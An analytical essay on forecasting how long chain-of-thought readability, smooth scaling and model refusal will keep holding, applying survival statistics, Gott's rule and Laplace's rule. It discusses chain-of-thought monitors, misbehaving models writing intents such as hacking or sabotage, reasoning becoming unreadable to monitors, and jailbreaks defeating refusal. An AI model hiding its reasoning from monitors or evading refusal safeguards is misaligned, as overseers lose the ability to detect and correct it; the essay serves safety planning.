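# How long safety-relevant regularities in AI systems will keep holding

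## What is being forecast and why safety depends on it

A safety-relevant regularity is a pattern in how AI systems behave or improve that has held so far and that safety plans rely on. Current practice relies heavily on three such patterns. The most capable language models write out much of their reasoning in readable text. Performance improves fairly smoothly as developers train with more computing power and data. And the models usually refuse to help with harmful requests. These patterns are observations about systems that companies have built over the past few years. No proof or law of nature guarantees them, and any of them could weaken or stop.

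Estimating how long such a pattern will last is the same kind of problem that actuaries solve for human lives and engineers solve for machine parts. But actuaries have records of millions of completed lives. In AI, the regularities are recent, their causes are only partly understood, and few comparable ones have ended.

### Three regularities and what rests on them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text from vast amounts of human writing. Many leading models now work through a problem in text before they answer or act, and researchers call this text the chain of thought (CoT). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that in the Transformer, the design underlying nearly all leading models, any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through text the model has already written. The chain of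 thought therefore works as a kind of memory. People can usually follow it because the model picked up human language habits early in training.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to write out its reasoning on hard tasks from its tendency to do so on easier ones, where it could manage without. The distinction affects how long readable reasoning will last, since a model can presumably lose a tendency more easily than a need.

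Monitoring is the safety practice that depends on readable reasoning. A CoT monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. This works better than one might expect because the reasoning of misbehaving models often contains explicit statements of intent. Korbak and colleagues gave "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, described a typical arrangement in which one leading AI agent reviews both the actions and the reasoning text of another. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing, including harmful behaviour, from its reasoning and actions.

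The safety cases that developers have begun to work on show most clearly how much depends on these regularities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defined a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of the most advanced training runs, though OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal it is still working towards. In November 2026, Pachocki and a team of OpenAI researchers called monitorability "a core pillar of our safety cases" in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* The team acknowledged that a monitor can also examine a model's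 actions or internal activity, but OpenAI has so far relied on the chain of thought as well. If the chain of thought stopped being informative, the safety case would have to rest on other evidence, which developers have relied on less.

Smooth improvement concerns a model's error in predicting text during pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers track this error as the pretraining loss or, in another form, as perplexity. A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts the loss from the model's size, its data or the computing power used to train it. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and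 reward to do things like write code and solve science problems.

"Smooth" here describes how a model's performance varies with its training inputs, not how steadily models improve from year to year. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Anyone who had extrapolated the earlier trend by date would have been badly wrong. The scaling law may still have held if the training inputs also grew or improved faster, but we can't tell from the dates alone.

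Developers rely on the relation between capabilities and inputs, such as computing power and research effort, to forecast when dangerous capabilities will arrive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the procedure. The developer identifies a level of capability at which serious misuse becomes possible, ties that level to a score on a set of tests, forecasts when models will reach the score, and prepares safeguards to match. The plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump a long way when inputs grow gradually. The team stated that it did not assume any limit on how fast capabilities could advance in calendar time. Continuity lets the team prepare for the capabilities that might plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for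 later. Forecasting a capability too late is worse than forecasting it too early. If progress stalls, the safeguards are ready too early and some effort is wasted, but after an unexpected jump a dangerous model exists before its safeguards do.

A newer proposal would depend even more on the same regularity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan summarised the idea, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Such a limit works only as long as loss remains a fair guide to what models can do.

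Refusal differs from the other two regularities in that developers deliberately create it and some users try to break it. After pretraining, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They also have to make it resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round this training. Shah and colleagues treated refusal as one of several layers, alongside systems that monitor for misuse and rules that restrict risky capabilities to vetted users.

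Developers rely on refusal when they release models to the public. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) lists measures including alignment, monitoring, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment) and safeguards that block misuse. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies in 2025 that had published safety policies similar to OpenAI's.

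Safety depends more on refusal as models become more capable. Shah and colleagues described two arguments a developer can make that a model is safe to release. One is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. The other is that it has the ability, but testers who tried hard to get at it (a "red team") found the safeguards strong enough. Once a model can cause serious harm, the first argument no longer applies, and the case for releasing it depends on safeguards that have to keep working for as long as people can use the model.

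### Holding now and holding later

A test can show that a regularity holds now, for particular models under particular conditions. Forecasting how long it will last means making predictions about future models, which developers may train with methods that nobody has tried yet.

Whether AI systems can be monitored now and whether they will remain monitorable can have very different answers. OpenAI (2025), in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, reported that reinforcement learning "at current frontier scales" did not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully. Less than a year later, Pachocki's team at OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent, and the AI Security Institute reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were already weakening. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which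 was carefully worded as a finding about the present, but a reader who took that result as a forecast would have been misled. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduced a study drawing on 25 expert interviews, treated the present state of oversight and its likely course separately, and that seems right.

The answer a person needs depends on the decision they are making. A company that releases a model for six months needs to know that its safeguards work today and will probably work for those six months. A regulator who bases a rule on monitoring models' reasoning, or a laboratory that plans a three-year research programme on it, needs to estimate how long the regularity will last. So does anyone deciding when to repeat a test that gave a good result.

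### The vocabulary of survival

An example with kettles illustrates most of the terms. Suppose a landlord buys 200 kettles that look alike. A hundred are flimsy, and each year half of those still working fail. The other hundred are sturdy, and each year a tenth of those still working fail. A tenant receives one kettle at random. The table shows the average number of kettles still working at each age.

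| Age | Flimsy, still working | Sturdy, still working | Share of all 200 still working | Chance of failing in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 100 | 100% | 30% |
| 1 year | 50 | 90 | 70% | 24% |
| 2 years | 25 | 81 | 53% | 19% |
| 3 years | 12.5 | 72.9 | 43% | 16% |

Before using the kettle, the tenant should put the probability that it is sturdy at 50%. This is a prior probability, a degree of belief held before seeing the evidence. Two years later the kettle still works. Of the 106 kettles that last that long, 81 are sturdy, so the probability rises to 81/106, or about 76%. This is the posterior probability. In general, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to one.

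The fourth column of the table is the survival function, usually written S(t): the probability that a thing is still going after time t. Forecasts about something that has already lasted a while need a ratio of two such values. If a regularity has reached age t, the probability that it lasts for a further time s is

S(t + s) / S(t).

A two-year-old kettle has an 81% chance (85.4/106) of lasting another year. The remaining 19% is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has lasted until then.

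The hazard rate in the table falls with age because flimsy kettles tend to fail earlier, so a surviving kettle is increasingly likely to be a sturdy one, even though no individual kettle improves. Age can therefore be informative even to someone who doesn't know how kettles work. But the effect depends on the mix of kettles. If all 200 were sturdy, the hazard would stay at 10% a year and the tenant would learn nothing from the kettle's age. If kettles wore out, the hazard could rise with age, and a kettle's long life so far would be a reason to expect it to fail sooner.

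People also summarise a forecast in a single number, and it matters which one they choose. The median remaining time is the point by which the thing is as likely as not to have ended. The mean is the average over all the possibilities. For the two-year-old kettle, if we count the year of failure as a full year, the median is five more years and the mean is slightly over eight. The mean is higher because a few kettles last much longer than the rest, with about ten of the 106 still working 20 years later. So "five more years" and "eight more years" can express the same belief. A safety planner who can check again in a year may find the 19% chance that the kettle fails before then more useful than either figure.

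### Forecasting from age alone

The tenant knew that there were two sorts of kettle, in what proportions, and how fast each sort fails. Nobody has comparable figures for regularities in AI. Korbak and colleagues, for instance, named several changes in training and model design that could make reasoning harder to read, but gave no rates for them. However, a forecaster nearly always knows, at least roughly, how long the regularity has held.

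Some methods are meant to forecast how long something will last from little more than its present age. They start with an ignorance prior, a distribution meant to express that nothing is known about the likely duration, and update it on the fact that the thing has lasted until now. Gott's rule, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed, converts the present age into a probability of lasting any further length of time. The simplest version, the Lindy estimate, sets the median remaining time equal to the present age, so a pattern that has held for four years has an even chance of holding for another four.

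We need to test whether a forecast from age alone is any good when the causes of a regularity are poorly understood, and when it does worse than the alternatives. One alternative is to look at how long similar regularities have lasted. Another is to work out what could end this one and how soon. The answer will depend largely on whether the hazard falls with age, as it does for the mixed kettles, or whether developers are steadily changing the conditions that kept the regularity going.

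Commentators now apply the Lindy estimate to AI trends. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) recommended it as the default for anyone who treats AI progress as a black box. Alexander also held that it is better to predict a trend by understanding the process behind it, which leaves open how much a forecaster has to understand before the trend's age stops being the best guide.

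## Defining the start, the end and the clock

To forecast from a regularity's age, a forecaster first has to decide when the regularity began, what would count as its end, and what measure of age to use (the "clock"). Years are the obvious clock, but age can also be measured in model generations or in the computing power ("compute") that developers have used for training.

The choice of start, end and clock often matters more than the choice of formula. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) gives Gott's rule as a probability of 1/(1 + Y) that a phenomenon will last at least another Y times its present age. By this rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 22% chance of ending within two years. Laplace's rule, an older formula that treats each year without a failure as one more successful trial, gives 20%, but using a different clock can raise the figure to 96%.

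### The start

The table applies Gott's rule to several start dates that a reasonable person might choose.

| Regularity | Possible start | Age in December 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Chain-of-thought prompting, January 2022 | 4.9 years | 29% |
| Readable reasoning | First public reasoning models, September 2024 | 2.2 years | 48% |
| Smooth improvement | First GPT model, June 2018 | 8.5 years | 19% |
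| Smooth improvement | OpenAI's scaling-law paper, January 2020 | 6.9 years | 22% |
| Smooth improvement | Faster rise in capabilities, September 2024 | 2.2 years | 48% |
| Refusal | First widely used chatbots, November 2022 | 4.0 years | 33% |
| Refusal | Release of the safeguards now in use, say June 2026 | 0.5 years | 80% |

Korbak and colleagues traced the chain of thought to papers from 2021 and 2022, which found that models did better when prompted to think out loud. *Trends in AI*, running estimates from the research group Epoch AI, dates the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024. For smooth improvement, Astral Codex Ten put the first GPT model in 2017, a year too early, but noted that most people date the "scaling era" from 2019. Counting from 2019 gives an age of seven years and the 22% above. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*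 dates the first chatbots trained on human feedback to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The best start date is usually when the present conditions began. For monitoring, this favours September 2024 over January 2022. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that when an ordinary model reasons aloud at a user's request, its reasoning is under the same training pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else it writes. Developers of reasoning models instead reward the final answer and largely leave the reasoning alone, so the reasoning can contain intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. The earlier period therefore provides little evidence about how long this newer arrangement will last.

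For a trend, the equivalent is to count from the last time it changed shape, as Astral Codex Ten recommended. But earlier changes are evidence too. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, used the example of large earthquakes in Chile. If all we know is that the last one came seven years ago, their formula gives a 52% chance of another within seven and a half years. If we also know that two others came in the five years before that one, the chance rises to 62%. Someone who counts from a trend's last change and ignores the earlier ones will tend to overestimate how stable the trend is.

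### The end

People who agree that readable reasoning is four years old may still disagree about whether it has ended. Two observers with the same evidence would agree on whether a useful end condition has been met. The example conditions below use arbitrary thresholds, but a forecaster has to fix some threshold before the results come in.

| Regularity | Gradual weakening | Sharp end |
|---|---|---|
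| Readable reasoning | A named monitor catches under 80% of misbehaviour in a fixed set of tests, at a fixed rate of false alarms, for two flagship models in a row | A leading developer announces a flagship model that does its long reasoning in a form people cannot read |
| Smooth improvement | The best score on a public capabilities index rises by less than half or more than double its usual amount over a year | A new model's score misses a forecast made before its release by more than a year's usual progress |
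| Refusal | A flagship model refuses under 95% of a fixed list of plainly worded harmful requests | Testers with a fixed number of hours find one prompt that gets answers to most of the list |

Korbak and colleagues suggested several measures that could supply the first of these conditions. Researchers could ask another model to rate how clear the reasoning is, test how well a model solves hard problems without writing anything down, or alter the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes. They could also directly measure how often monitors catch misbehaviour in test environments, which is closest to what a safety plan needs, though the other measures may give earlier warning. The condition has to specify the monitor because a better one could offset a decline in the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues did not say how much monitorability is enough.

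When a regularity weakens gradually, the chosen threshold largely determines when it ends. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of misbehaviour today and that figure falls by five points a year. The regularity ends in one year if the threshold is 90%, and in five if it is 70%. A sharp end is easier to date but gives less warning. Korbak and colleagues described experimental designs that let a model reason at length in its internal numerical states without putting any of that reasoning into words. If a leading developer adopted such a design, readable reasoning could end for that developer's models with a single release.

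How long a regularity holds also depends on whose models the condition covers. Suppose there are five leading developers, and each has a 10% chance per year of releasing a model with unreadable reasoning. If these chances were independent, the probability that at least one developer did so within a year would be 41%, and the probability that all five did would be one in 100,000. Developers copy one another, so the real probabilities would be closer together. A company writing a safety case for its own model can ignore the other four developers, but a regulator whose rule depends on every advanced model being monitorable has to use a figure nearer 41%.

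Average behaviour and the worst case can differ even more, especially for refusal. If one user in 10,000 has a prompt that always bypasses refusal, the overall refusal rate falls by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, but that user can get any harmful help the model is able to give. A forecast that models will "still refuse" in 2028 could therefore be right on average without being useful to someone worried about a single determined attacker.

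A trend can end by speeding up as well as by slowing down. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the November 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. If the end condition covered only a slowdown, these faster gains would count as the trend continuing. For a developer who prepares safeguards by extrapolating the old rate, missing a speedup is more dangerous than missing a slowdown, so the condition for smooth improvement in the table has both a lower and an upper limit.

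### The clock

Gott's rule gives the same forecast whether an age is recorded as seven years or 84 months, but the forecast from Laplace's rule depends on how time is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil described two seismologists who have both seen a decade without earthquakes. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade, while the other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Sevilla and Erdil's corrected formula removes the discrepancy and, when the event has never happened, matches Gott's rule.

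The choice of clock can change the forecast, because a calendar year does not always contain the same number of model releases or the same amount of compute. Gott's rule can use any quantity that accumulates as its clock. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gave the example of album sales. Someone who buys a copy might treat the purchase as a random draw from all the copies that will ever sell, and so expect future sales to be about as large as past ones. If sales have recently risen sharply, as many copies again could sell in a few months, even if the album is ten years old.

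Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This rate describes individual models, but if each year's training uses five times as much compute as the last, the cumulative total soon grows at nearly the same rate.

Now take a trend that is seven years old. On the calendar, its median remaining time is seven more years. On the compute clock, the trend has an even chance of lasting until developers have used as much compute again as they have used so far. More generally, if C is the total so far, the chance that the trend lasts until the total reaches C′ is C/C′. With fivefold growth, the chance of lasting another s years is therefore

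1/5ˢ.

This falls to one half when s is 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. The same rule, applied to the same trend on the same day, gives two medians that differ by a factor of 16.

| Clock | Age of the trend | Median remaining, in calendar time | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
| Model generations, if there have been six and a new one now comes every six months | 6 generations | 3 years | 40% |
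| Tenfold increases in training compute | About 5 increases | 7 years | 22% |
| Cumulative training compute | All compute used so far | 5.2 months | 96% |

The trend's age does not appear in the formula 1/5ˢ, so the formula would also give 5.2 months for a trend that had lasted 70 years under the same growth. Ord reached a matching result by a different method. As with the mixed kettles, a constant but unknown hazard rate makes the expected remaining time grow with age. Ord showed that this Lindy effect persists even if the hazard rises as a power of time, but disappears if the hazard rises exponentially. When compute grows exponentially, a constant risk per unit of compute becomes an exponentially rising risk per year.

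The choice to use cumulative compute as the clock matters much more than the precise growth rate. Epoch AI gave a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold a year for the growth in training compute, which means it doubles every 4.6 to 6 months. Another option is to count the total capacity of the world's AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The median would then be about seven months, still far less than seven years.

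The older doomsday argument, which estimates how many people are still to come from how many have already lived, has the same problem. It isn't obvious whether to count births or years of human life, and the choice changes the estimate. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* (2012), an internet forum post, noted that about 100 billion people had been born, so at current birth rates another 100 billion would take roughly 700 years. Counting years of life instead gave about 200 years, because people in the past died younger and recent populations are so large.

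### Matching the clock to the cause

Engineers have had to choose a clock for measuring lifetimes for decades. Duchesne and Lawless (2000), in *Alternative time scales and failure time models*, gave the example of an aircraft, whose age could be measured in years, flight hours or landings. With enough recorded failures, an engineer can look for the clock on which lifetimes vary least. *Choice of the best time scale for system reliability analysis* (1993) reported that combining several measures of use could make lifetimes considerably more uniform. AI regularities have too few recorded failures for this, so a forecaster has to choose the clock by thinking about what would cause the failure.

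Readable reasoning could fail in several ways, and they suit different clocks. Korbak and colleagues warned that the reasoning may drift away from ordinary English as developers scale up reinforcement learning, so the natural clock for this is the amount of reinforcement learning that goes into a model. Developers might also train the reasoning text directly, to make it shorter or less offensive. They decide this afresh for each model, so model generations are a better measure. A new architecture could also make the reasoning unreadable, and because that depends on research, researcher-years are a plausible clock. How long refusal lasts may depend more on the number of attempts to break it than on any of these. Calendar time does suit some causes. For example, Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes about two years to build, which limits how quickly developers can respond to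 a shortage of computing power.

Cumulative compute is a poor clock for most of these causes. Landings wear out an airframe because they all happen to the same aircraft, but compute spent on a model in 2023 doesn't wear out a different model trained in 2026. The size of the largest single training run is usually a better measure. If nobody knows whether a regularity will fail at ten times today's scale or a thousand times, it makes sense to count tenfold increases, which brings the median back to seven years if growth stays steady.

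The record so far is also weak evidence against the cumulative clock. In December 2023, refusal in widely used chatbots was about a year old. Under Gott's rule, it had a 25% chance of lasting three more years if its age is measured in calendar time, and a 0.8% chance if measured in cumulative compute, assuming that grows fivefold a year. Models still usually refuse. But this is only one case, and refusal is on the list of regularities partly because it has survived.

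Growth in training compute may not stay steady. Epoch AI found that longer training runs had supplied about a third of the growth in scale since 2018, and that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit developers may reach around 2027. They could respond by using more chips. If growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, the median of roughly five tenfold increases would take about 12 years instead of seven. Converting a forecast measured in compute into a date therefore also requires a forecast of compute growth.

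The formula can matter more than the choice of start date and clock. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* estimated the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AI able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human) by 2036, given that nobody had done so between 1956 and 2020. Laplace's rule gave 20%. Davidson thought the rule's starting assumption, a 50% chance of success in the first year, was absurd, and replaced it with one chance in 300, based partly on how long other ambitious technologies had taken. The estimate fell to 4%. Measuring time in researcher-years instead of calendar years raised it to 8%, and using the compute of the largest training run raised it to about 10%. Davidson found that the start date made little difference.

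This is because Davidson's prior contained a lot of information. If we already expect success to take centuries, it hardly matters whether the failures so far cover 20 years or 64. On the same formula, starting the count in 2000 would raise the 4.2% only to about 4.8%. With an ignorance prior, the age is nearly all the evidence, so an error in the start date or an unsuitable clock directly distorts the forecast.

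## Calculating remaining time from age alone

Two arguments lead to Gott's rule, which forecasts how much longer a thing will last from its age. One assumes that the observation comes at a random point in the thing's lifetime, and the other assumes no knowledge of how long such things last. Laplace's rule gives nearly the same forecasts after many successful trials.

### A random moment in a lifetime

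Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, described visiting the Berlin Wall in the summer of 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondering how long it would last. Gott had no special knowledge of East-West relations. The date of the visit depended on a holiday, not on when the Wall was built or would come down, so Gott treated it as a random moment in the Wall's existence. On that assumption, there was a 50% chance that the visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's lifetime. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the lifetime has passed, so the remaining time is three times the Wall's age. At the end, three quarters have passed, so the remaining time is a third of its age. Gott therefore told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, in November 1989.

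One correct prediction at even odds is little evidence for a method, but the reasoning applies to much more than walls. Gott justified it with the Copernican principle, which astronomers use to assume that an observer's position in space is unlikely to be special. He extended the principle to the moment in time when the observer looks.

The general version is the delta-t argument. Let t be the present age, s the remaining time and T = t + s the total duration. If the moment of observation is random, the fraction of the lifetime that has already passed, t/T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The thing will last at least Y times its present age again if T is at least (1 + Y)t, which means that t/T is at most 1/(1 + Y). The chance of a random number between 0 and 1 being that small is 1/(1 + Y), so

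P(s ≥ Yt) = 1/(1 + Y).

The formula reproduces Gott's Berlin Wall forecast. It gives a 3/4 chance of the Wall lasting at least another 2⅔ years (a third of its age) and a 1/4 chance of it lasting at least another 24 years (three times its age). The difference, 50%, is the chance Gott gave of the Wall lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years.

The same method works for any confidence level. Caves showed that, for a central interval with probability f, the remaining time runs from (1 − f)/(1 + f) to (1 + f)/(1 − f) times the present age.

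*How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, by Monton and Kierland, gives the example of a park visitor who knows nothing about geysers and comes across one that is already erupting. A stopwatch beside it shows that the eruption began 10 minutes ago.

| Probability | Multiply the age by | Remaining time for the geyser |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/3 to 3 | 3 minutes 20 seconds to 30 minutes |
| 80% | 1/9 to 9 | 1 minute 7 seconds to 90 minutes |
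| 95% | 1/39 to 39 | 15 seconds to 6½ hours |

The intervals widen quickly as confidence rises. The upper limit is nine times the lower limit at 50% confidence and 1,521 times at 95%. For many decisions, a single probability is more useful than an interval. The geyser has a 9% chance of stopping within the next minute, a 14% chance of lasting at least another hour, and a 0.7% chance of lasting at least another day.

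### Starting from ignorance about the duration

The delta-t argument does not explicitly use a prior probability. A Bayesian would ask which prior beliefs about the total duration lead to Gott's rule. Caves recounted that Buch, one of Gott's critics, suggested a Bayesian version of the argument and that Gott endorsed it.

The calculation starts with the Jeffreys prior, an ignorance prior that gives each possible total duration T a weight proportional to 1/T. Every doubling of duration then has the same weight, so an eruption is as likely to last between 10 and 20 minutes as between 20 and 40 minutes, or between 10 and 20 years.

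The visitor then learns that the eruption is 10 minutes old, which rules out any total under 10 minutes. It also counts against very long totals, because a visitor who arrives at a random moment is less likely to find a long eruption at that age. The chance of arriving during the tenth minute is 1 in 20 for a 20-minute eruption and 1 in 200 for a 200-minute one. In general, the chance is proportional to 1/T.

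Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this chance, so the posterior is proportional to 1/T × 1/T = 1/T². To make the probabilities add up to one, we multiply by the present age, which gives a posterior density of

t/T², for T ≥ t.

The probability that the total is at least (1 + Y)t is the area under this curve from (1 + Y)t upwards, which is again 1/(1 + Y). The table shows the effect on the visitor's beliefs.

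| Total length of the eruption | Relative weight before reading the stopwatch | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 minutes | 1 | 1/2 |
| 20 to 40 minutes | 1 | 1/4 |
| 40 to 80 minutes | 1 | 1/8 |
| 80 to 160 minutes | 1 | 1/16 |
| Over 160 minutes | 1 for each further doubling | 1/16 in all |

The forecast requires both factors of 1/T. If the visitor only ruled out totals under 10 minutes, every remaining doubling would keep the same weight, and there would be no usable forecast. Caves rejected the factor that comes from the visitor's random arrival, and so questioned whether Gott's rule is justified at all.

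The choice of prior also needs a defence. Gott defended the Jeffreys prior mainly by arguing that it agrees with the Copernican principle. Monton and Kierland considered this defence circular for anyone who wants independent support for the delta-t argument. They thought the strongest argument for the prior came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who asked what it would mean to know nothing about the scale of a quantity.

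Suppose Ann times eruptions in minutes, Ben times them in hours, and neither has any idea how long eruptions last. Since they are equally ignorant, Ben should give 1 to 2 hours the same probability that Ann gives 1 to 2 minutes. But 1 to 2 hours is 60 to 120 minutes, and two people with the same information should agree about the same event, so Ann must think 60 to 120 minutes is as likely as 1 to 2 minutes. If this holds for every unit of time, the range from T to 2T must have the same probability for every T, and only a prior proportional to 1/T has that property.

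Multiplying all durations by a constant α should leave the form of the prior w unchanged. This requires w(αT) = w(T)/α, so w(T) ∝ 1/T. A prior that gave every minute equal weight would not meet this condition. It would make 60 to 120 minutes 60 times as likely as 1 to 2 minutes, which strongly favors longer timescales even though we assumed no knowledge of scale.

Jaynes's argument also gives a forecaster a way to check whether the Jeffreys prior is appropriate. Monton and Kierland imagined that the visitor had misread the stopwatch, which showed years instead of minutes. A visitor who would keep the same forecast numbers and only change "minutes" to "years" is ignorant of the scale. Anyone who would hesitate knows something about how long geysers erupt and should use that knowledge.

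There is no limit to the number of doublings, so the weights in the Jeffreys prior add up to infinity and it is not strictly a probability distribution. Buch objected to Gott's rule on these grounds. Gott replied that this does no harm, because the probabilities add up to one after the visitor has taken the age into account. Caves accepted this reply, though he disagreed with Gott about most other things.

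### Counting successes

Laplace's rule does not require any assumption about when the observer arrived. Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, an English translation of a work from 1814, began with an urn that holds two balls, each of which may be white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. This was certain to happen if both balls are white and had a 1/4 chance if only one is. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now 4/5 and 1/5. The chance that the next draw is also white is therefore

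4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10.

Laplace then replaced the two possibilities with a continuous range. Let p be the unknown probability of success on each trial, and suppose that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After n successes in a row, the weight of each value is proportional to pⁿ, so high values gain at the expense of low ones. The probability of m further successes is the average of pᵐ under these new weights:

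∫pⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For a single further trial, the chance of success is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which leaves a 1/(n + 2) chance of failure. Multiplying the one-step chances together gives the same result as the integral. After ten successes, for example, the chance of three more is 11/12 × 12/13 × 13/14, or 11/14.

Laplace's formula is Gott's rule with n + 1 in place of the age. The extra 1 is why Sevilla and Erdil's two seismologists disagreed, and it matters less as the trials become shorter and more numerous. If we count the geyser's 10 minutes as ten successes, the chance of at least another 10 minutes is 52%, but if we count them as 600 one-second successes, it is 50.04%. Gott's rule gives 50%.

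Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons, so the rule was a method for people who know only the past record.

Laplace also noted that we can't learn anything about future throws of a coin from past ones if someone changes the coin before every throw. The rule only works if the unknown probability p stays the same from trial to trial. This condition is hard to meet for a regularity in AI when each trial is a new model and developers keep changing how they train models.

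### The Lindy effect

The idea that old things tend to have long futures also has a history outside astronomy and probability theory. Ord traced the name "Lindy" to an anecdote Albert Goldman published in 1964, about regulars at Lindy's delicatessen who predicted how long comedians' careers would last from how much exposure they had already had. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned it into "Lindy's Law" in 1982, under which a person will on average produce as much again as they have produced so far. Nassim Taleb popularised the idea in *Antifragile* (2012) with the example of a book that has been in print for 40 years. It can be expected to stay in print for another 40, and if it survives ten more years, for another 50 after that.

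The expected remaining lifetime of most things shrinks as they get older, but for things that follow Lindy's Law it grows. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*, called this "anti-aging".

People use the term "Lindy effect" for several different claims. The broad claim is only that older things tend to have more time left. The narrow versions say that the remaining time equals the present age, but "the remaining time" could mean either the mean or the median. Ord pointed out that the two can't both always equal the age.

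To see why, we need the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of surviving falls as a power of time. If something with a Pareto lifetime has reached age t, the chance that it lasts at least another s is

(t/(t + s))^α.

The chance falls faster when the exponent α is larger. Setting the expression equal to one half gives a median remaining time of (2^(1/α) − 1) times the age. The mean remaining time is 1/(α − 1) times the age if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

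| Exponent α | Median remaining time | Mean remaining time | Chance of lasting as long again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 × age | Infinite | 71% |
| 1 | 1 × age | Infinite | 50% |
| 2 | 0.41 × age | 1 × age | 25% |
| 3 | 0.26 × age | 0.5 × age | 13% |

The median remaining time equals the age only when α is 1, and the formula is then the same as Gott's rule. The mean equals the age only when α is 2. According to Ord, Eliazar proved that if the mean remaining time is always a fixed multiple of the age, the lifetimes must follow a Pareto distribution. *The Median Residual Lifetime* contains a related theorem that the median remaining time rises linearly with age only if the lifetimes follow a slightly more general Pareto distribution.

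With an exponent of 1, the mean is infinite even though the median is modest. In the table of eruption lengths, each row covers durations twice as long as the row above but has half the probability. Each doubling therefore adds about 6.9 minutes to the mean, and there are infinitely many doublings. If we count anything longer than another year as exactly one year, the geyser's mean remaining time is about 1.8 hours. With a cut-off of a million years, it is about 4.1 hours. The median is 10 minutes in both cases. As Ord observed, the mean depends entirely on durations far longer than any observed, so the median is a much safer summary.

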